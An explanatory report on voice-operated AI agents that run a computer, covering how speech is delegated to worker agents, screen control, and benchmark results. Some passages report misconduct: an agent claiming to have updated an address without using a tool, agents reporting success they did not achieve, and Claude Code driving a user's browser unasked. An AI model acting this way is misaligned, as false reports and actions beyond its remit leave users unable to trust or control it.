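# AI agents that operate a computer by voice: how they work and what oversight they need

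## What it means to run a computer by voice through several agents

Voice-operated computer agents are AI systems that take spoken instructions and carry them out on a person's computer, using the applications, files and online accounts already there. While the user talks, the software can read a calendar, search email, write a document or fill in a web form, and it can run several such tasks at once. The clearest example is ChatGPT Voice for the desktop, which OpenAI released on 23 July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, offer products with some of the same parts.

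Older speech software generally performed one action for each spoken command. Newer systems may take dozens of steps between one command and the next, and the user may be in another room for most of them. This raises questions about what a person must be able to see, approve, stop and check afterwards.

### The parts of the system

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with limited human input between them. The tools may be a search engine, a program that runs code or a connection to a mail account. A chatbot asked for a restaurant only writes a suggestion, while an agent might look up free tables, read the result, try another evening and fill in the reservation form.

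A *computer-use agent* operates software through the screen, pointer and keyboard, as a person would. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), this makes the agent flexible, because a model that can handle buttons, menus and text fields needs no special interface for each program. But there is often a better method than screen control. Calendar and mail services usually offer a direct connection, which OpenAI calls a plugin and Anthropic calls a connector, and an agent can use it to fetch next week's appointments without looking at a window. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic ranks screen control last, as "the broadest and slowest" method, and reserves it for things that nothing else can reach. An agent that operates a computer may therefore spend much of its time working without the pointer.

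The *voice model* listens and speaks to the user and passes work to other models, which is called *delegation*. In ChatGPT Voice, the voice model is GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, which means it can listen and speak at the same time. It keeps the conversation going while a stronger model searches or reasons in the background (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The background model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI opened the role to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 9 September 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

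A *coordinator* is the model that divides work among several agents, follows their progress and collects the results. Each *worker agent* carries out one delegated task, usually in its own *thread*, a separate running conversation with its own context, permissions and history. The coordinator may be the voice model or another model. OpenAI writes in its launch notice, *ChatGPT Voice is now in the desktop app*, that GPT-Live speaks, listens and coordinates work at the same time, so the roles of voice model and coordinator seem to overlap in that product. According to the release notes quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT desktop app with GPT Voice for talking through work*, users can start a chat by voice, then ask ChatGPT to start, check or steer work in other threads.

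### A work trip as an example

OpenAI illustrated the desktop launch with a work trip, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026). The user asks ChatGPT to look for conflicts in the calendar, search the inbox for flight changes and write notes for the coming meetings. In the meantime, the user can make coffee or do other work. OpenAI's example ends there, but a real traveller might well also ask ChatGPT to rebook the flight if it clashes.

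In a system with all the parts above, the voice model takes in the sentence and the coordinator opens a thread for each job. One worker queries the calendar, another searches the mail, and a third gathers information about the meetings and writes the notes. They return their results to the coordinator, and the voice model tells the user what they found. The rebooking has to wait because it depends on both the calendar and the inbox.

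The requests differ in what they change. The calendar check and the inbox search only read data, so if a worker makes a mistake, the user gets a wrong answer but the calendar and inbox stay the same. The notes are a new document, which the user can correct or delete before anyone else sees it. Rebooking gives up the user's seat, may cost money, and changes an agreement with an airline that may refuse to change it back. A *consequential action* is one that is hard to undo, or that affects money, other people, accounts, security or private data.

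The reading needs oversight as well as the rebooking. If a worker misses the airline's second email or takes a departure time to be in the wrong time zone, the error does no harm until another worker buys a ticket based on it. The time zone is a realistic worry because, as OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* explains, Voice relies on the device or browser time zone to interpret words such as "tomorrow". The page advises users to check that setting if an answer seems off.

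The request is also ambiguous. A flight that lands forty minutes before a meeting across town doesn't overlap with anything in the calendar, but the user would still miss the meeting. "It" could mean the original flight or the changed one. The user hasn't set a limit on the fare or ruled out moving the meeting instead. A human assistant would probably ask the user to clarify, and whether an agent does the same matters more here than how accurately it clicks.

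### Dictation, commands, answers and actions

People have talked to computers for decades, and products that do quite different things have similar names. A quick way to tell them apart is to compare what each does when someone says "rebook the flight."

With dictation, the spoken words "rebook the flight" appear in a text box, where the user can read and correct them before anything happens. OpenAI's *Using voice* distinguishes the company's dictation feature, which turns speech into prompt text before sending, from Voice, a live conversation that goes on as work continues. Product names don't always make this difference clear. Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026) notes that the company used to call its dictation feature "Voice Mode", and distinguishes that feature from the new two-way calls.

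Fixed voice commands work by matching speech to a list of known operations. Dragon, a long-established speech-recognition program, combines these commands with dictation. Apple Voice Control, which comes with Macs and iPhones, lets a person open an application, scroll, or click a button by saying its name. It can also number the items on the screen so that the user can call out a number to choose one. The standard list has no command for "Rebook the flight", so the user must rebook by giving a command for each click. The behaviour is predictable because the same words produce the same operation.

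A voice assistant that only answers questions would explain the airline's rules on changes or describe where to find the right button on the website. It may search the web to do so, but it would not change the booking.

When asked to change a flight, a system that acts on spoken requests opens the booking, chooses another flight and, if its permissions allow, pays for it. If it misunderstands the request, it can buy something the user didn't want, whereas dictation software would only have typed a wrong word.

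These are kinds of use more than kinds of product. Someone can dictate a prompt to a coding agent, which then acts without any voice model, and someone using ChatGPT Voice can ask a casual question and then start a task. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, but that figure combines Voice and Dictation, so the number who let agents act on spoken instructions could be far smaller.

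### From a developer beta to a desktop conversation

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic opened a computer-use beta that let developers direct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and recommended starting with low-risk tasks. The model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Even so, early corporate users were trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

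Operator followed on 23 January 2025, for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that worked in its own remote browser, so it could order groceries but had no access to the programs and files on the user's machine. A user could run several tasks at once by opening several conversations, such as ordering a mug in one while booking a campsite in another, but had to coordinate the tasks personally. OpenAI listed managing calendars among the tasks that were difficult for Operator. In July 2025 the company made Operator part of ChatGPT.

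In 2026, the agents moved on to users' own computers. Anthropic brought computer use to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, first on Macs and as a research preview, as Engadget reported in *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*. According to the Claude Code documentation from May, only one session at a time can control the screen, and other applications are hidden while Claude works. On 16 April, with *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), OpenAI had instead given its programming agent, Codex, its own cursor, so that several agents could work on a Mac in parallel while the user carried on in other applications. Windows users did not get this background control at launch, VentureBeat reported. Claude gained a version of background control for Macs in September. According to Gangwar, in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*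 (2026), Claude works in the background where it can, asks once per session before going full screen, and waits for the user to stop typing before it takes the keyboard.

Live speech was the last part of this arrangement to be added. OpenAI released GPT-Live for phones and the web on 8 July 2026. The next day, it brought Codex into the ChatGPT desktop application alongside ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks such as research and reports. On 23 July, OpenAI connected the voice model to both agents and to the computer control that Codex had gained in April. This launch covered macOS and Windows on the Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans. According to OpenAI's release notes for business customers (OpenAI, 2026), people could at first direct Work and Codex by voice only from the desktop application or a paired iPhone. Cursor added live voice calls with its coding agents on 6 November.

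### How the products differ

Much of what OpenAI now sells as ChatGPT Voice runs without access to the user's computer. Work on the web and on phones runs in the cloud and cannot directly reach local files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. The desktop version can use local files and applications with the user's permission. Anthropic has both live speech and computer control, but announced them as separate features.

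| Product | Live speech | Operates the user's own machine | Several agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice, desktop (OpenAI) | Yes, full-duplex | Yes, with permission | Yes, through one conversation |
| ChatGPT Voice in Work, web and mobile (OpenAI) | Yes, full-duplex | No; uses connected apps and a cloud browser | Coordination by voice listed for desktop only |
| Claude voice mode (Anthropic, July 2026) | Yes, in turns | No screen control announced; uses connected tools | None announced |
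| Claude computer use (Anthropic, May to September 2026) | None announced | Yes; background use on Macs only | One session on the screen at a time in Claude Code, as of May |
| Cursor voice chat (November 2026) | Yes | Coding work only | Yes, in projects that have several workers |

Anthropic updated Claude's voice mode on the same day as OpenAI's desktop launch. Kobsik's *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models* (2026) contrasts Claude's turn-taking with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time. In September Anthropic began merging its office agent with its ordinary chat (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*), so talking to Claude and letting it use the computer may not stay separate.

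Whether an agent controls the screen is a poor guide to how much is at stake. *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests, among other uses, asking Claude to push a meeting back by 30 minutes. That takes one request to a calendar service and no control of the screen, but it can rearrange the afternoon of everyone invited. A computer-use agent, by contrast, may spend an hour clicking through a test version of an application and affect nobody.

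### Who gains

Programmers were an obvious audience for the desktop launch. Forlini describes them as heavy AI users and one of the most lucrative parts of the market. They can set a key that starts a voice conversation while they work in another application. Voice is similarly useful to anyone whose hands are busy.

The larger benefit may go to people who cannot easily use a keyboard or mouse because of paralysis, tremor, repetitive strain injury or the loss of a limb. Dragon and Voice Control already let many of them use a computer, but only through a great many spoken commands. To rebook a flight this way, a person has to open the browser, select each field, spell out a booking reference, scroll through the options and correct recognition errors. An agent could reduce this to one request and a few decisions. But the agent, rather than the person, then directs each step, so the person has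 to judge work they did not see being done.

This case rests on how the systems work, and the launch documents contain little evidence from disabled users. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-Live include human ratings of pleasantness and conversational flow, but no separate results for people with disabilities. When OpenAI mentioned accessibility in its Operator announcement, it was referring to public-sector services, such as enrolment in city programmes.

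Some of the people who could gain most from voice control have difficulty speaking, since a stroke or cerebral palsy can affect the voice as well as the hands. ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode treated silence as the end of a turn and could interrupt a speaker who paused. GPT-Live should tolerate pauses better, although OpenAI cautions that a long pause may still trigger a reply.

Starting a task by voice is also easier than controlling it by voice. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Voice does not accept spoken approval, so the user must approve actions with on-screen controls. In Claude Code, the user stops computer use by pressing a key. Someone who relies on speech can start a task by voice but may then need a helper, or a second program such as Voice Control, to approve the next step or stop the task.

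## How speech becomes a task for an agent

Before an agent can rebook a flight, other software has to turn the user's voice into a request the agent can work on. Engineers have built this step in three main ways. Each makes the user wait at a different point and can lose a different part of what the user said.

### Three designs

The oldest design is a chain of three models, which engineers call a cascade. One model transcribes the speech, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a third model turns the reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. The language model never receives the sound, so it can't tell a firm "Tuesday" from a doubtful one, and it has no recording to check if the transcript has "Thursday" by mistake. The chain is also slow, because each model waits for the one before it. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed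 six systems on spoken requests that needed tools. A chain built from OpenAI models took 10.1 seconds on average to reach the answer, while the five systems that process speech directly took between 4.3 and 8.4 seconds.

In the second design, used by ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a single model takes in audio and produces audio, but only in turns. The model keeps the tone and pacing that a transcript drops, and it answers sooner. It still can't start answering until a turn detector, a much smaller model, predicts that the user has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a prediction made too soon cuts the user off, while one made too late makes the reply feel sluggish. Someone who says "move it to Tuesday", stops to look at a diary and then adds "no, Wednesday" may find the model already answering the first half.

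The third design is the full-duplex model, such as GPT-Live. OpenAI says the model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It has no separate turn detector, so it can wait through a pause if the user's sentence sounds unfinished.

But a full-duplex model has no definite point at which the request is complete. A turn-based model waits until the system decides, rightly or wrongly, that the utterance is finished, while a full-duplex model can start work on half a sentence and hear the other half later. The rest of ChatGPT still requires separate messages, so a server divides the conversation into messages as it happens. According to Uberti and Malkani, the wording, timing and even the speaker of the newest message can still change.

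The voice model also has to produce sound continuously, which leaves it little time to think, so it has to delegate harder work. The Batch, a newsletter on AI, collected OpenAI's launch figures in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 answered 75.2% of questions correctly and Advanced Voice Mode 0.7%. Most of that gain presumably comes from GPT-5.5, which did the searching. Human raters comparing the quality of conversation preferred GPT-Live-1 about three times in four.

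### Delegation in GPT-Live

When a user starts a voice conversation in ChatGPT, a server opens a session for the back-end model, the stronger model that does delegated work, and loads the conversation so far. Uberti and Malkani write that this saves time because the back-end model has already processed the context when the first request arrives. The server keeps the session open as long as the user keeps talking.

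The information the back-end model receives with each request depends on how the developer has set up the system. OpenAI's developer guide describes two arrangements. In the first, GPT-Live supplies the conversation context to a back-end model that OpenAI runs, which returns its results directly to GPT-Live. In the second, the developer's own application runs the back end. GPT-Live sends the application only a short notice with a delegation identifier and a time stamp, but no description of the task. The application has to use the running transcript and its own records to work out what the user wants. OpenAI tells developers to keep enough history to make sense of a bare "yes" or a correction such as "Thursday, not Friday".

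In the second arrangement, the model that acts on the request therefore works from text, as it would in a cascade. GPT-Live may have detected the hesitation in "Tuesday", but the agent that books the flight receives a transcript. OpenAI recommends telling the back-end model that transcripts can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections, and that it should ask about unclear details instead of guessing. When a string has to be exact, such as an order number or an airline booking reference, the user can type it and the application can pass it to the back end unchanged.

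Audio has its own path through the system, so a slow search does not delay speech. The application can send GPT-Live two kinds of update on the task: a silent note, such as "checking Thursday availability", which GPT-Live can use if the user asks about progress, or a result to say aloud. Each update carries the original delegation identifier, so that the system can match it to its request, and is limited to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.

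OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives a short example of this. The application passes the conversation context to Codex, asks it to answer in two short spoken sentences, and returns the answer under the delegation identifier. GPT-Live then paraphrases the answer, as OpenAI trained it to do, instead of reading it word for word. If the new ticket is non-refundable, the user will hear so only if Codex includes that fact in its two sentences and GPT-Live keeps it in the paraphrase.

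The identifier shows which request a result belongs to, but not whether the user still wants the result. The user may also not know that a task is finished, because someone may have interrupted the spoken answer. OpenAI leaves both problems to application developers, and advises them to number each revision of a task and to check the booking record and the audio separately. OpenAI develops the ChatGPT desktop app itself, so it has to handle both problems there.

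### A front end with its own tools

Alibaba's open-source system, Qwen-Audio-Agent, also has one model to talk and another to work. According to *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the front-end model can use tools directly for quick jobs and delegates only the longer ones. GPT-Live can reach tools only through its back end.

The handover also differs, because Qwen's front end writes a self-contained objective for the back end, including the limits the user has set, and doesn't automatically pass on the conversation history. This keeps the back end's instructions short and clear, but the back end can't recover anything the front end left out. If the user says "Tuesday" and then "no, Wednesday" a second later, but the front end writes "Tuesday" in the objective, a back-end model with only the objective would not detect the conflict, though one with the whole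 conversation might.

The system keeps a record of each delegated task's objective, progress and results, whatever happens in the conversation. If the user talks over a spoken reply, the speech stops but the task continues. Cancelling the task takes a separate request, which works only if the back end supports it. If a task finishes while the user is speaking, the system waits for a suitable moment to report the result.

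Deng and colleagues tested the division of labour on 134 requests to an in-car assistant with 41 tools. They ran the same recordings through three set-ups.

| Which model uses the tools | Short requests completed (of 86) | Multi-step tasks completed (of 48) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end only | 83 | 14 | 72.4% |
| Back end only | 71 | 37 | 80.6% |
| Either, as the front end chooses | 84 | 38 | 91.0% |

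The front end alone handled short requests well and mostly failed at long ones. Sending everything to the back end more than doubled the number of long tasks completed, but completed twelve fewer short ones, which suggests that the handover introduces errors. Short tasks also took longer, averaging 4.3 seconds against 1.6 seconds in the mixed set-up, where the front end could choose whether to hand over. The back-end model working from typed text completed 90.3% of the cases, so speech did not lower the mixed set-up's overall completion rate. Alibaba ran this test itself, and the result may not apply to a desktop, where a single request can involve far more than 41 well-defined functions. GPT-Live's design is closest to the second row, but it uses different models and might not fail at the same short requests.

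### What the benchmarks measure

Full-Duplex-Bench measures how a voice model handles pauses, takes its turn, reacts to interruptions and responds to the small "mm-hmm" sounds that listeners make. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier voice model for developers. That is a large improvement, but GPT-Live-1 is not unusual among current models. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, it scores 97.3% on conversational dynamics and ranks fourth of 36 models, behind a leader at 98.9%. Scores this close to the maximum do little to show which of the top models is better. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would carry out a task correctly, such as booking the right flight.

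The tests that OpenAI calls Tau3 come closer to that. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created them under the full name τ³-Bench. One part, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), puts a voice agent on the phone with a simulated customer, played by a language model through a speech synthesiser. The customer has a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight, and the agent has tools that read and change a company's database. At the end, the software compares the database with the state it should be in and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. τ-Voice has 278 tasks, 50 of them for an airline.

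Voice agents' scores have risen fast. In results that Ray and colleagues published in March 2026, voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Sierra later put the best voice score at 67%, up from 30% for a model from August 2025. By the end of October, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.7% on Sierra's leaderboard for English (cited in He, Zhao and colleagues, *Joi-Bench-Task*, 2026). OpenAI says its model ranks first when GPT-6 Astra does the reasoning. Voice agents have roughly reached the level text agents had in the spring, but they still fail about one task in seven.

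Even this test is an imperfect guide to the work trip. An airline's agent has a written policy and a function for changing a ticket, while an agent on the user's computer may have to navigate a website and decide whether a cheaper fare justifies an early start. The simulated customer is also more patient than most people, has a perfect memory, and never waits for a tool to finish.

Voice agents also fail for reasons other than mishearing. Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed conversations, and the reviewers traced 26 to the agent's transcription and 29 to its reasoning. Agents often got stuck at the start because they couldn't take down a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't used any tool. OpenAI notes in its guide to testing voice agents that a natural-sounding confirmation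 doesn't prove that the action took place.

### "Tuesday, no, Wednesday"

People often correct themselves when they speak, and sentences like "move my flight to Tuesday, no, Wednesday" are difficult for all three designs. Lin and colleagues tested systems older than GPT-Live on 100 recordings of real people who hesitated, restarted and changed their minds as they spoke. The best of them, GPT-Realtime, completed 59% of the requests that contained a self-correction. The cascade completed 18%, probably because its transcriber can finalize the first version of a sentence before the speaker corrects it.

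In one recording, which is very close to the example of the work trip, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished. Starting early helps explain why it was the fastest system in the study on average, but this saves time only if the user doesn't go on to change the request. Of the six systems, only GPT-Realtime made both changes and reported the result correctly.

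Waiting for the end of a turn is sometimes an advantage. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) compares a research system with Ultravox, a turn-based model, on the same test. Ultravox did better on some measures because it never called a tool too early. The research system often spoke when the user paused, but it kept listening while it spoke, so it usually had the whole request by the time it called a tool.

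GPT-Live can hear a user say "no, Wednesday" at any time, even after it has delegated the change to Tuesday and a worker agent is looking at flights. The correction reaches GPT-Live first, and interrupting the conversation does not stop the worker. According to OpenAI, the application has to switch the task to Wednesday, ignore any results for Tuesday, and cancel the old work if it can. It should tell the user that the work is cancelled only after confirming that it is.

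How much harm the delay does depends on what the worker was doing. OpenAI suggests that developers start "speculative" lookups from a half-finished sentence and discard the results if the user changes course. This is sensible for a search, because looking up Tuesday's flights unnecessarily does no harm. But if the worker has already bought a Tuesday ticket, discarding the result doesn't recover the money. A system can safely act early on the parts of a request that only read data, but should wait until the user has clearly finished before acting on the rest.

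Researchers at Tencent (He et al.) tested how GPT-Live handles changes that arrive while tools are running. In one set of 20 conversations, the simulated user made five requests and then withdrew one. GPT-Live respected the withdrawal in 40% of the conversations and reported the unwanted result in the rest. The other four voice agents in the study respected it in 85% to 95%. GPT-Live did better when the user asked for one result first (80%) or added a request (75%).

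The 40% figure is rough because the test had only 20 conversations, so each one moved the score by five points. The tools were simulated and returned information after a set delay, and the researchers scored what the agent said, not whether it stopped anything. Unwanted information about a hotel is a small nuisance, but the result shows that a voice model can take in a spoken "never mind" and still fail to carry the change through to the end of the task, which is the same problem as the Tuesday ticket.

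GPT-Live was the best of the five at resuming an interrupted report. Counting what it said before and after the user broke in with a pause or a question, it left out 3.5% of the report's items, while the others left out 23% to 79%. But it took the longest to stop talking, at 2.5 seconds on average.

A misheard date is harder to catch than a late correction because the user doesn't know about the error. If GPT-Live mishears "the thirtieth" as "the thirteenth", the agent receives a valid date, finds a flight and has no obvious reason to doubt the date. An agent that has also read the calendar might notice that the new flight leaves two weeks before the meeting. Otherwise, the user can notice the mistake when the voice model reads the result back, if it mentions the date and the user is listening. If the agent has only searched for flights by then, the user can say the date again.

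### Accents and atypical speech

These errors probably affect some speakers more than others. Ray and colleagues reran their retail tasks, changing only the speakers' accents. The average completion rate fell by 10 percentage points, more than with background noise. The effect depended heavily on the provider. xAI's agent dropped from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, and the researchers call the findings indicative. All three models are also older than GPT-Live, so its sensitivity to accents could be quite different.

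Lin and colleagues recorded real people, including speakers from Korean and Russian backgrounds, but their twelve speakers are too few to compare accents. Every conversation in the study by He and colleagues used the same synthetic voice with no background noise, so its results for GPT-Live describe what happens when the user is easy to understand.

There is even less evidence on atypical speech, such as a stammer or the slurred speech that can follow a stroke. Ray and colleagues worry that voice agents will serve people with speech impediments badly, but leave testing different speech patterns to future work. A stammer might be especially difficult for a system that acts early, because repeated sounds and long breaks within a word resemble the hesitations that already cause problems. Voice control could matter most to people who can't easily use a keyboard, but the published scores are a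 weak basis for them to decide whether to rely on it.

### What OpenAI's system card covers

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model for safety. OpenAI published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) with the voice models on 8 July, fifteen days before it connected them to the desktop. The card deals mainly with what GPT-Live might say.

OpenAI used two sets of spoken prompts. The first came from real conversations that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI picked cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. The second was synthetic, written to test the limits of OpenAI's policies. On the real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1 for illicit behaviour, up from 0.74 for the older system, and 0.96 for self-harm, up from 0.89. Its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI says is not statistically significant. Gains were larger on the synthetic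 prompts, for example from 0.57 to 0.84 on mental health. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, these scores don't measure how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use.

Testers inside and outside the company also tried to break the model's safety training. Their tests included impersonation, scams, voices that sound like a child's and distorted audio. During a conversation, separate safeguards check both sides and can steer or interrupt a reply, or end the call.

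OpenAI ran its evaluations with delegation switched on, as in the product, but the card reports no tests of GPT-Live directing an agent on a desktop. For delegated work, the company relies on the safety training and safeguards of the model that receives the task. It also considered the voice models a limited cybersecurity risk, partly because they had little access to tools of their own, and promised to review that judgment before giving them more. The promise may or may not cover the desktop launch, since the new tools belong to the agents and GPT-Live only directs them.

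Relying on the back-end model makes sense for requests that are harmful in themselves, because a capable model can refuse to help with a fraud whoever passes on the request. It is less able to catch a mistake made in passing on an ordinary request, because a ticket for Tuesday looks as harmless as one for Wednesday. The card gives no figures for how often GPT-Live passes on the wrong date or leaves out a correction, and OpenAI appears not to have published a later card that covers desktop use or a newer version of the voice model.

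## How an agent operates a computer, and how well

If a worker agent has to rebook a flight and the airline offers no direct connection for software, the agent must use the website as a customer would. It does this by repeating one short cycle, often dozens of times.

### The screen-and-action cycle

The cycle begins when software on the computer sends the model a screenshot, along with the user's request and a record of the agent's earlier actions. The model then chooses one action from a short list: click, type, press a key, scroll, drag, wait, or declare the task finished or impossible. On the airline's page, it might choose to click "Change flight".

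To click the button, the agent has to find its position in pixels, a step called grounding. Some models produce the coordinates themselves, while other systems use a second, smaller model. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) studied one of these two-model systems in detail, the open-source Agent S2. Its large model writes the next step in words, a small vision model turns the words into coordinates, and the software clicks there. The large model then looks at a new screenshot to check whether the click had the intended effect. If the page now lists flights, the cycle starts again from that page. If a cookie notice was covering the button, the agent has to close the notice and try again.

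Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context, so systems drop the old ones. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) kept a text record of every action but only the 20 most recent screenshots. With that limit, an agent that saw a fare at step 3 no longer has the screenshot at step 40 and has to rely on whatever it wrote down.

The operating system can also supply an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of on-screen elements that exists mainly for screen readers. It gives each element's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy, so the agent can read "button: Change flight" instead of recognising the button in a picture. The tree can also include elements that are out of view. But it depends on the labels the application's developers wrote, and a seat map drawn as a single image may not appear in it. A third method, Set-of-Marks, numbers each clickable element in the screenshot,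 much as Apple Voice Control does for people.

Models have become good enough at reading screenshots that many no longer need this help. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element in crowded professional software, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the software vendor MindStudio. Astra still misses about one element in fourteen, though most web pages are simpler than the screens in that test.

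### Direct connections and code

Suppose the user asks to move Thursday's meeting by half an hour. If the agent works through the screen, it has to open the calendar, find the right week, open the meeting, change two times, save, and answer a question about notifying the guests. If it uses the calendar's programming interface, or API, instead, it sends one request with the meeting's identifier and the new times, and the calendar service returns either the updated meeting or an error message. Code also saves steps when working with files. For example, an agent can rename 300 photographs with one command.

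Product developers prefer these routes because they involve fewer steps, which saves time and leaves fewer chances to click the wrong thing. They also return text, which the agent can check more easily than a picture of a page.

Agents still need screen control because many small airlines, clinics and local councils offer no direct connection. TechRadar expects that businesses may need fewer custom connectors with GPT-6 Astra.

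Many agents combine the methods. Jang and colleagues gave every model they tested a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. The command line helped with some tasks, but in others models tried to use it to bypass the interface and failed.

The user may not know which method an agent will choose. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to find out why a page had a horizontal scrollbar, then stepped away from his computer. When he came back, a window opened in his regular Firefox browser and went to the relevant part of the page. He hadn't told Claude Code to control a browser, and had been fairly sure that it couldn't trigger mouse movements or keyboard shortcuts.

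### Slow steps and wasted steps

Early computer-use agents were very slow. Abhyankar and colleagues found that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they expected a person with basic computer skills to do in under 30 seconds. They timed Agent S2 and another open-source system, GTA1, on 39 tasks. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions accounted for about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. Calls to large models, which planned the next action and judged the last one, took nearly all the rest. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each call included the history of all previous steps.

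The leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The researchers measured this by writing out an efficient human route for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, and comparing these routes with the published runs of 16 agents. Poor grounding caused 23% of GTA1's errors and added as many as 30 steps to a single task. Agents could save time by grouping actions, such as filling in four empty fields visible in one screenshot before taking another.

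The systems in the timing study used GPT-4.1 and o3, which are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a newer test with much longer tasks, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a skilled person needs a median of roughly 1.6 hours per task. Agents can therefore be faster than people on long jobs. But few users will watch the screen for 40 minutes, so users may miss mistakes they would have caught by watching.

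### Screens that change between screenshots

Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that a typical agent takes one screenshot every three to five seconds and hears nothing. It misses anything that appears and disappears between screenshots, including video, moving slides and short notices. If an airline's site shows "Payment failed" for two seconds and then returns to the booking page, the agent may never see the message. It could then report that it had changed the flight.

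Li and Shi built a software layer that checks the screen about three times a second between steps and keeps the frames that show a change. It also transcribes speech coming from the computer. At each step, the model writes a short description of what is new, which stays in its context after the frames are removed. In one task, the agent had to count how many of five customer reviews contained the word "excellent" on a page that showed them one at a time in rotation. Its descriptions from earlier steps let it add up the answer.

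The researchers tested eight models on 100 tasks of this kind, such as following a meeting, monitoring a live dashboard or reacting to a notice that closes by itself. The layer raised success rates by as much as 48 percentage points without any retraining. Most of the benefit came from the written descriptions, and how the software selected frames made little difference. The extra frames worsened one newer model's results, those of Gemini 3 Flash. The layer also adds delay, which outweighed the benefit in some browser games.

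On tasks with spoken content, agents with the layer succeeded every time, while streaming voice models recognized the words accurately but couldn't act on them. ChatGPT Voice combines a voice model, GPT-Live, with agents that can act. But GPT-Live takes its audio from the user, so the worker agent could use a voice message playing on a web page only if the system also captured the computer's own sound.

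### Is computer use largely solved?

The strongest evidence of how well agents operate a computer comes from a test called OSWorld. Each task gives an agent an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with ordinary applications such as a browser, an office suite and an email program. When the agent stops, a program checks the result, for example whether a spreadsheet contains the right formula. People complete 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the test, according to gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview*.

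Agents passed that level some time ago. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% from screenshots alone in August and the top system at 90.2%. In model makers' figures collected by R&D World (2026), three of Anthropic's strongest models scored about 85%, within half a point of each other. These scores suggest that the test has little left to measure. But according to Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, a near-perfect score means that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux, which doesn't establish that it could do a day's office work.

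OSWorld 2.0 is a better test of that. It has 108 long tasks, each graded at many checkpoints. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while a full score counts only tasks in which the agent passed them all. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. These are almost certainly partial scores, because the best full score listed by Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists a higher full score, 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading.

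The difference between the two scores matters a great deal to a user. An agent that finds a suitable flight, checks the calendar, fills in the passenger's details and then buys a ticket for the wrong day has passed most of its checkpoints but left the user with a useless ticket.

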